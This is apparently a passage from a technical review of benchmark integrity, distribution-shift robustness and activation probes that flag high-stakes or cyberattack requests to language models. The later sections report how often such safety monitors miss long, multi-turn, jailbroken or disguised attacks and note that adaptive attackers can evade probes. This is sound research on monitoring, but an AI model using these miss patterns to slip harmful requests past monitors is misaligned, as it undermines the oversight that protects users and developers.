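| Protection | Mainly guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | leaks and selection | outsiders can't check the items |
| Semi-private set | public leaks | users must trust the companies that receive the items |
| Limited submissions or feedback | selection | developers learn less about their errors |
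| Dated refreshes | leaks and selection that build up over time | scores from different versions aren't comparable |
| Parallel set | mistaking memory for skill | the result depends on how well the sets match |

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, uses both private and semi-private sets. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version has 120 tasks of each kind, besides its public tasks. Only a few trusted people have access to the private tasks, which decide the prizes in the foundation's competition. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, because the tasks have to be sent to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time.

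This arrangement makes direct comparisons harder, because a commercial model and a competition entry get their official scores on different tasks. Small secret sets also give imprecise scores. At 50% accuracy, a score on 120 tasks has a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points.

ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap between the two scores may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But the gap would also narrow if models could solve nearly all the tasks in both sets.

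Competitions can limit selection by splitting the test data. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, uses one part for a public leaderboard and another for the final ranking, as *The Ladder* (2015) describes. This protects the final ranking, but public scores can still become inflated. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move together, though some competitions had large gaps between them.

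*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The organisers released the test set 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. A team could still have labelled the files by hand in that time, so the organisers also ran the leading entries on a private set, and saw no major changes in the ranking. When few attempts are allowed, a technical fault can eliminate a good system. In the earlier Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook's own team got no final score because its entry had run-time problems on the hidden set.

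A leaderboard can instead accept many submissions but reveal less about each one. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt propose reporting a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, so that developers can't accumulate small gains by luck. This works less well if a benchmark has many separate scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulated attacks on several language-model leaderboards. On Open LLM, the attacks inflated the overall score by 11.93 points at the 90th percentile when attackers could see feedback on individual tasks, compared with 3.48 points when they could see only new records in the overall score. Hiding the task scores would reduce the risk, but honest developers would no longer see where their models fail.

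ARC Prize also releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year, so that leading models are tested on tasks that have had less time to leak. In the first two versions, a model looks at a puzzle and gives an answer, while the third consists of interactive games, so scores from different versions can't form one trend. Testing older models on each new version would link the scores, but that costs money, and companies eventually withdraw old models. Even a new version with the same kind of task may differ in difficulty, as the ImageNet rebuild did despite great efforts to match the original.

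Secrecy makes faulty items harder to find. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could read its tests and compare them with the task descriptions, which outsiders can't do with a private set. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but committed to publishing it once three independently developed open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came sooner. They also held back a few extra problems, in case the main set leaked through the companies whose models they tested.

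## Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by more than ten points but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Many other shifts work the same way, and for these a developer can choose the best model by its ordinary test score and needs a robustness benchmark only to measure how far accuracy falls. The exceptions mostly involve shortcuts, and an average over the whole test set can hide them.

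### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They scored each model on ordinary test data and on shifted data, then plotted one score against the other.

They first put both scores through the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it stretches the top of the scale, where one extra point removes a large share of the remaining errors. After this step, the models often lay close to a straight line:

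Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, for example, models with ordinary accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% would score about 72%, 82% and 95% under the shift. The relationship is curved when plotted in percentages, because each extra point of ordinary accuracy adds about 0.9 points of accuracy under the shift between 80% and 90%, but about 1.5 points between 90% and 99%.

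R² is the share of the variation in the transformed shifted scores that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (estimating the pose of rendered objects) | new lighting and textures | 0.975 |
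| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | new cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17 tissue | new hospital | no clear line |

Where a line described the relationship between models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy under shift, training a model for longer, on more data or with different settings only moved it along that line. Even a model trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 was on the same line.

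On Camelyon17, by contrast, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. The range stayed wide when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model, so the random seed alone doesn't explain it. They list iWildCam among the datasets with a precise trend, but for models trained from scratch, the fitted line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

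A high R² also depends on including models with very different scores. At an R² of 0.98, the scatter around the line is about 14% of the spread in shifted scores, or about 1.4 points if those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The line can then separate weak models from strong ones, but it can't reliably rank two models whose ordinary scores differ by one point.

### Why a line could appear

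Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified model of the data. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Their inputs follow spherical Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in each direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now a shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Substituting the new values gives

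Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, which is why the classifiers fall on a line. The last term differs between classifiers, but it is very small when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ.

The derivation also suggests that the line can fail when the shift is related to what the classifiers learned, because the last term can then be large. This can happen when an opponent designs the shift against the classifiers. A reversed shortcut should have a similar effect, since many classifiers will have learned the same shortcut.

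The line can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. This may be why Gaussian noise gave a poor fit on CIFAR-10. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. But the theory can't be used to predict which real shifts will follow a line, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully explain why fog does and plain noise doesn't.

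### Effective robustness

If accuracy under shift usually rises with ordinary accuracy, a model that scores high on a shifted test set may just be more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate after the shift, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5.

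They therefore subtract the accuracy that the trend predicts, and call the result effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β(x) is the accuracy under shift expected of a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. The estimate of β for ImageNet comes from 78 models trained without special robustness methods.

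The following example uses three invented models and the line from the ImageNet rebuild, new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 71.0% | 68.6% | +2.4 |
| Q | 84% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0.0 |
| R | 70% | 60.0% | 57.5% | +2.5 |

R has the highest effective robustness, but Q is the better choice because it is 13 points more accurate under the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a special training method changes a model's accuracy under the shift. If such a method turned Q into R, its relative robustness would be −13 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

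Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods for improving robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, meaning no accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. On ImageNetV2, the main exceptions among the more accurate models had trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points. Extra data did not always help. Of two networks that used the same 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

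Effective and relative robustness can also give conflicting results in practice. One test scored each model on its worst result across several neighbouring video frames. Models trained against small pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. These models lost less accuracy between frames but were less accurate to begin with.

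Effective robustness also depends on which models define the trend. ImageNet-A's creators kept only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while stronger ones improve steeply. Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on either side of ResNet-50 because a single straight line would have fit both groups poorly.

Models trained on other data raise a different problem. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10, on both CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version. The classifiers lost less accuracy between the two sets than the trend predicted, so they had positive effective robustness. But neither set came from their training data, so they had no advantage on the original set to lose. They still did somewhat worse on the rebuilt set, which suggests that its pictures are harder for current methods.

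### Subpopulation shift can bend the line

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, looked at shifts that change only the proportions of known groups. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, with 90% of the training data from a majority group and 10% from a minority. The shifted test sets contained equal shares of both, so

ordinary accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

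accuracy under shift = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Three of the datasets contained a shortcut. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority was outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In these datasets, minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy formed a pronounced curve, which Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape". The curve was much less pronounced in the three datasets where the minority was merely rare. Strengthening the shortcut in a controlled experiment made the curve more pronounced, which is good evidence that the shortcut causes it.

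In some parts of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. Three invented models show how this can happen while both overall scores rise:

| Model | Majority | Minority | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 96% | 65% | 92.9% | 80.5% |

From model 1 to model 2, ordinary accuracy rises by 8.5 points and accuracy under shift by only 2.5. From model 2 to model 3, ordinary accuracy rises by 7.4 points and accuracy under shift by 13. The probit transform doesn't make the relationship linear, since the slope is still about 0.2 for the first step and 1.0 for the second.

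Liang and colleagues point out that the curve is not inevitable. Someone could toss a coin for each picture to decide whether model 1 or model 3 classifies it. The combination would get 88% on the majority and 57.5% on the minority, which is two points worse than model 2 on the majority but 12.5 points better on the minority. Mixing two models this way gives results on a straight line between them, and none of the trained models came close to such a line.

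The bend matters for methods that estimate accuracy under shift without labels, such as the one in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). Measuring how often two models give the same answer requires no labels, and for neural networks this agreement often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that these predictions are systematically too high when there is a shortcut. A likely reason is that models that rely on the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so they still agree when they are wrong.

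*ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods for predicting accuracy under shift, also found that the methods failed on subpopulation shifts with strong shortcuts. On individual object classes of PACS, which lack such shortcuts, five of the methods did reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. PACS differs from the other datasets in other ways too, so the controlled experiment by Liang and colleagues is stronger evidence about the cause.

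### Noisy labels and shortcuts can reverse it

Under some conditions, models with better ordinary accuracy have worse accuracy under shift across the whole test set. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this reversal with two datasets. One was a version of Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour helps predict its label. They flipped some of the labels and trained small networks until they fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With few flipped labels, the two accuracies rose together, but with many, accuracy under shift fell as ordinary accuracy rose.

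The second dataset used satellite images in which the region was related to the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models on it under different conditions:

| Label noise in training | Model fits all training labels | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | positive |
| probability of 0.5 | yes | negative |
| probability of 0.5 | no | positive, but weaker |

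So the shortcut reversed the trend only when the models also memorised wrong labels, and stopping training early prevented the reversal. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not how often it happens with ordinary data.

A model can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of that example. It gives each detail a small weight, and these weights do little harm on ordinary data, but their effects can add up under a shift. Suppose a linear classifier is correct about an input by a margin of 3, and gives a weight of 0.1 to each irrelevant feature. If a shift moves every irrelevant feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction, each one reduces the margin by 0.05. With 20 such features, the margin falls by 1 and the answer remains correct, but with 100 it falls by 5 and the answer is wrong.

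More training data can make this worse, because at the same rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with a linear classifier and noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift.

### What an average can hide

A test set can show a positive trend overall even if it contains many items on which better models do worse. Take a test set with 900 ordinary items and 100 on which a shortcut is reversed:

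| Model | 900 ordinary items | 100 reversed items | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 87.0% |

A leads overall because it gets 45 more ordinary items right than B and only 40 fewer reversed items. If *p* is the share of reversed items, A scores (95 − 75*p*)% and B scores (90 − 30*p*)%, so B leads once *p* exceeds 11.1%. With equal numbers of both kinds, B would score 75% and A 57.5%. The half-point difference overall is well within sampling error, but the 40-point difference on the reversed items is about six standard errors, even with only 100 of them.

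Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for hidden groups like this. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted items each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then gives every item *j* a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

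corr(ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the selected items) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models, calculated after a probit transform. The second keeps the number of selected items close to a chosen size, S. The method uses no information about what the items show. These are the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Shifted items | Items in the subset | Share |
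|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects, four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86 for the full shifted set and −0.60 for the subset OODSelect chose. In TerraIncognita, the images that OODSelect left out tended to resemble the training data, for example by showing a bobcat in the centre of the picture in daylight. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

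### Could the selection create the effect?

A search for a negative correlation can find one in pure noise. Suppose that 1,000 models answer 2,000 questions, and that success on each question is unrelated to ordinary accuracy. By luck, the better models will do slightly worse on about half of the questions. The correlation for each of these questions is only about −0.025 on average, but the effects add up, so accuracy over all 1,000 of these questions would have a correlation of about −0.6 with ordinary accuracy. For a new group of models, the correlation on the same questions would be close to zero.

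Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to select the items and a separate group to measure the reported correlation, so a pattern due only to luck should have disappeared. For the chest X-rays, they also repeated the test with different families of networks in the two groups. The correlation changed in strength, but the conclusion stayed the same. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The items that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not simply picking hard items.

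Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but shortcuts are not necessarily the cause. Wrong labels can produce the same pattern, especially in two-class tasks, because better models' predictions match them less often. The test on frequently missed items doesn't rule this out, because those items include both mislabelled and hard ones. Wrong labels could hardly account for 77% of the chest X-rays, but they might contribute to the smaller subsets. The three largest shares in the table all come from two-class tasks, so it would be worth rechecking a sample of those labels.

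A correlation also shows only how consistent a relationship is, not how steep. If a ten-point gain in ordinary accuracy came with a one-point loss on 77% of the X-rays and a 20-point gain on the other 23%, accuracy on the whole set would still rise by 3.8 points. A negative correlation in a large subset therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy for the patients in it.

The main checks also use new models but the same images, so they don't show whether new images of the same kind would behave the same way. Finding such images requires knowing what the selected ones have in common. For the chest X-rays, the subset differed from the full set in patients' sex and race, in how often medical devices were visible, and in one category of pleural conditions. With 55,000 images, though, even small differences are statistically significant. For the photographs and sketches, the researchers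 had AI models describe what was distinctive about the selected images. They consider these descriptions unreliable. One description of the PACS subset was "extreme weather conditions", although the shifted images in PACS are sketches.

In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive trend "is often" an artefact of averaging. They changed this to "can be" in the abstract of the published version, which fits the evidence better, since the subset was small in PACS. Among vision-language models not trained for these tasks, correlations on the subsets were still positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The subsets therefore reveal a weakness of models trained on particular data and are not difficult in the same way for every model.

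*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that many benchmarks show accuracy on the line because their shifts don't include harmful changes in shortcuts, so they can't test whether a model avoids shortcuts. This is a good reason not to treat a positive trend as proof that shortcuts are harmless. But if researchers accepted only benchmarks without the trend, they could no longer use benchmarks to find out how common harmful shortcuts are.

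### Scoring by the worst environment

One way to keep an average from hiding a failure is to score each environment separately and report the worst result. Jia and colleagues recommend this for detectors of synthetic media, where an environment is a combination of generator, subject matter, processing and method of capture. If R_e(f) is the expected error of model *f* in environment *e*, the worst-environment risk is

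R_rob(f) = sup_{e ∈ E} R_e(f)

For a finite list of environments E, the supremum is the largest error. In the earlier example, it is 80% for model A and 40% for model B, so B is better by this measure. Worst-group accuracy in WILDS follows the same principle.

The worst-environment risk also limits the error on any mixture of the listed environments. If a share q_e of the data comes from environment *e*, the error on the mixture is a weighted average, and an average can't exceed its largest term:

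Σ q_e R_e(f) ≤ R_rob(f)

So B's expected error will be at most 40% however common the reversed items become. This limit applies only to the listed environments. Nagarajan and colleagues prefer the worst case for a related reason. Benchmarks such as PACS have only three or four training domains, too few to represent the range of domains a model might be used on, so an average over them means little.

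However, the score may depend on very few examples. The NTIRE 2026 challenge used 42 image generators and 36 kinds of alteration, which makes 1,512 combinations before accounting for subject matter. If 10,000 fake images were spread evenly across these, each combination would have fewer than seven, and the worst result would depend mostly on chance.

Choosing a model by such scores is even riskier. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups in all but one dataset had only two examples. The researchers chose settings by average group accuracy on validation data, but these scores were much higher than the test results and were sometimes higher for worse settings. A model that is right half the time on a group has a 25% chance of getting both of its two examples right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their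 errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly look perfect on that group. A score based only on the worst group would be even more sensitive to chance, because the other groups could not offset the error.

Measuring a group's accuracy of 70% with a standard error of two points takes about 525 examples from that group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random sample would need about 52,500 items to include that many. Collecting extra examples from the rare group is much cheaper, but a developer can do this only for groups already known to matter.

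## Classifiers trained on synthetic data and tested on real data

Some cases are so rare, private or dangerous that developers can't collect many real examples. They can instead train a classifier on synthetic data from a generative model or simulator. Testing it on a held-out part of the same synthetic set measures only in-distribution performance, because the same generator made both parts from the same instructions. To learn how the classifier will do in use, developers have to test it on real data, and the result depends on how they labelled and filtered that data.

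### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Companies that offer language models want to detect dangerous conversations, but having a second language model read everything is expensive. An activation probe adds almost no cost because it uses numbers that the first model already computes. For every token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input.

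In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then to write what people in them might say. In the high-stakes half of one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is illegally discharging waste into the sea. In the low-stakes half, a teacher tries to revive her pupils' interest in composting. The final training set had about 8,000 texts in four languages, with varied lengths, tones and styles.

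The main probe reads one of the middle layers of Llama-3.3-70B. If **a**ₛ is the list of activations for token *s*, the probe computes

score = Σₛ wₛ (θᵥ · **a**ₛ), where wₛ = exp(θ_q · **a**ₛ) / Σₜ exp(θ_q · **a**ₜ)

Training sets the two vectors θᵥ and θ_q. The first gives each token a score, and the second determines how much that token counts in the weighted average.

The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets:

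| Dataset | Content | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | chats with an AI assistant | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | assistants using software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | medical reports | 604 |
| Mental Health | social media posts | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

ToolACE is itself synthetic, so only five of the six test the step from synthetic to natural text.

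The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets, so the chance that it ranked a random low-stakes text above a random high-stakes one rose from less than 1% to about 8%. A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than which words are alarming.

At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, only about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct at that rate. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more computation. Their probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation of the larger language models.

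The paper gives the mean AUROC of the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so it is less clear how far the probe trails it on this metric.

The probe's results also varied considerably between datasets. Its AUROC was 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, but on Mental Health it did worse than every language-model monitor. Many of its false alarms there were on very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE it often missed cases that were high-stakes only because of the circumstances. For instance, a request for a share price is usually routine, but it is high-stakes if a trading firm will act on the answer at once.

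Four of the datasets had spare labelled examples, which McKenzie and colleagues used to continue training the probe. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, raised the mean AUROC on these datasets, though the paper shows this gain only in a graph. With more examples, the probe scored higher than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic texts remained useful even with 256 real ones. The additional training makes the test data in-distribution, so these higher scores apply to a developer who already has labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used.

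### When one model writes the training data and labels the test

GPT-4o also labeled the outside datasets. It rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10 and also rated its own confidence. The researchers discarded texts with stakes ratings from 4 to 7 or low confidence, then kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts.

Discarding the ambiguous texts makes the test easier than monitoring real traffic. Suppose a probe ranks 92% of pairs correctly when both texts are clear, but only 65% when at least one is borderline. If half of all pairs in real traffic include a borderline text, the AUROC there would be about 0.79, compared with 0.92 on the filtered test.

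The shared labeller could also raise the score, because the probe may have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's high-stakes labels, including its mistakes. To check the labels, the paper's main contributors rated 20 texts from each dataset, with two people rating each text. Their high-or-low ratings agreed with GPT-4o's on about 87% of the texts and with each other's on about 78%. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts require knowledge of a particular culture, the figures were 75% and 58%.

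A shared labeller could raise a probe's measured accuracy above its agreement with people. If GPT-4o's label matches people's judgement 87% of the time, and a probe reproduces GPT-4o's label 90% of the time whether or not people agree with it, the probe's measured accuracy is 90%, but it agrees with people only about 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13). A probe that always agreed with people would have a measured accuracy of 87% and would appear worse. However, the people in this check agreed with one another less often than with GPT-4o, so there may be no single human standard to train towards.

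### Long inputs and the probes for Gemini

McKenzie and colleagues' training texts were rarely longer than a page. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe what can happen when inputs in use are thousands of times longer. They work at Google DeepMind, and their probes look for requests to Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. They deliberately left some kinds of data out of training and validation:

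| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless security conversations with several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long harmless inputs | no | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
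| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks disguised by another language model | no | no | yes |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. Data of the same kind can come from different sources even when it appears in all three columns. For example, the short harmless requests used for training and testing came from different Google products.

The training set includes real user traffic and attacks that security experts selected, so this only partly tests synthetic training data. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic, as are the long test inputs, which the researchers made by attaching large amounts of public code to short requests. The long harmless inputs average more than 900,000 tokens.

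These are the results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received instructions to act as a monitor:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
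| Attention probe with rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Highest single tokens (one MultiMax version) | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 38.52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The attention probe missed only about 10% of short attacks, but long inputs dilute the signal. If a probe took a plain average of token scores, with each harmful token scoring +10 and every other token −1, a 100-token request containing 50 harmful tokens would average 4.5. With the same 50 harmful tokens in an input of 900,000, the average would be almost exactly −1. An attention probe gives the harmful tokens more weight, but almost 900,000 others can still outweigh them.

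Training on long inputs cut the miss rate to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost. These inputs can have up to a million tokens, and their activations don't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

The probe with rolling windows avoids this problem by averaging over only ten neighbouring tokens at a time and using the highest average as its score. In the example, that score is 10 no matter how much harmless code surrounds the request. The probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although it had trained only on short inputs.

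Taking a maximum has the opposite risk, because a longer input offers more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each separate ten-token window in harmless text independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of setting off the alarm. A harmless input of 1,000 tokens would then cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59%. This is probably why the MultiMax version in the table, which scores an input by its highest-scoring single tokens, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

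The 3.03% figure may be slightly optimistic because Kramár and colleagues designed the new probes for long inputs and chose this one for further experiments after seeing the test results. But the difference from 87.88% is far too large for that choice to explain.

Neither remedy helped much with the other shifts. The rolling-window probe still missed 42% of the disguised attacks and 26% of the multi-turn attacks, even though it had trained on multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against an attacker who adapts to the probe.

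### How many synthetic examples a probe needs

A developer who can generate training texts must decide whether to ask for more kinds of text or for more examples of each kind. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared three concepts:

- High-stakes means the same as in McKenzie and colleagues' work, and the test uses four of their six datasets.
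- Harmful means that an assistant's reply could injure someone who follows it.
- Instruction means that the reply does what the user asked.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. The probes trained on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, and Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 outside datasets totalling 6,462 conversations. In most of the datasets for the second and third concepts, the same user message appears once with a good reply and once with a bad one, so a probe that detects only the topic would classify about half of these conversations correctly.

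AUROC rises quickly with the first examples and then levels off. Checkervarty fitted this curve to the results for each dataset:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^−k)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and *k* sets its steepness. When *n* equals *m*, the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median *m* was 22 examples for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction.

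To see what the difference means, take two invented probes that both start at 0.50 and approach 0.90, with *k* = 1:

| Training examples | AUROC if m = 22 | AUROC if m = 164 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 590 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The real curves show a similar contrast. When the generators received a description of the kinds of conversation in the test, reducing the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of the high-stakes probes by at most 0.024 and that of the instruction probes by between 0.076 and 0.208.

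### The coverage test

The instruction concept might need more data because each kind of conversation is harder to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the others. Checkervarty's coverage test distinguishes these explanations. Every training example belongs to a kind that corresponds to one of the test datasets. For each dataset, the test compares probes trained on examples of its own kind, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without its own kind. It yields three measures:

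- R is the half-gain size for the whole mixture divided by the half-gain size for the dataset's own kind. It is 1 if any kind is as useful as any other, and equals the number of kinds if only the dataset's own kind helps.
- G is the AUROC gain from all the other kinds, as a share of the gain from the whole mixture.
- T is the AUROC of a probe that trains on one kind and then has to classify examples of the others.

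The half-gain size for a dataset's own kind was similar under every concept, at 7 to 11 generated examples. The concepts differed in how well one kind substituted for another. These are medians, first for generated training examples and then for real ones:

| Concept | Kinds | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 4 | about 1; 1.5 | 95%; 95% | 0.98; 0.87 |
| Harmful | 4 | about 2; 2.5 | 90%; 76% | 0.86; 0.75 |
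| Instruction | 6 | about 5; 4.7 | about 67%; 51% | 0.80; 0.59 |

This is probably because a reply can fail to follow an instruction in unrelated ways. In one dataset, the assistant refuses needlessly. In another, it repeats its answer from an old document after the user supplies a new one. Learning to recognise refusals therefore teaches a probe little about recognising outdated answers. High-stakes situations seem to have more in common, at least in these four datasets.

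A developer can measure T on generated data alone, before collecting any real conversations. For K kinds, Checkervarty suggests the estimate

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With six kinds and a T of 0.80, the estimate is 3, so the mixture would need about three times as many examples as one kind. The measured ratio was about 5. Checkervarty found that the estimate was within a factor of two for most datasets, which is accurate enough to distinguish a concept that needs dozens of examples from one that needs hundreds.

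Checkervarty trained the probe on only 22 synthetic examples, but decided when to stop by checking it on a separate set of real labelled conversations from the same sources as the test. This set had 1,908 conversations for high-stakes, 290 for harmful and 404 for instruction. Using it this way is a form of tuning on the target domain, which a developer with no real conversations could not do. Many of the fitted half-gain sizes are also imprecise, and a third of the curves have intervals that span more than a factor of ten. The order of the concepts is better supported, because it was the same for real training examples and broadly held for three other language models.

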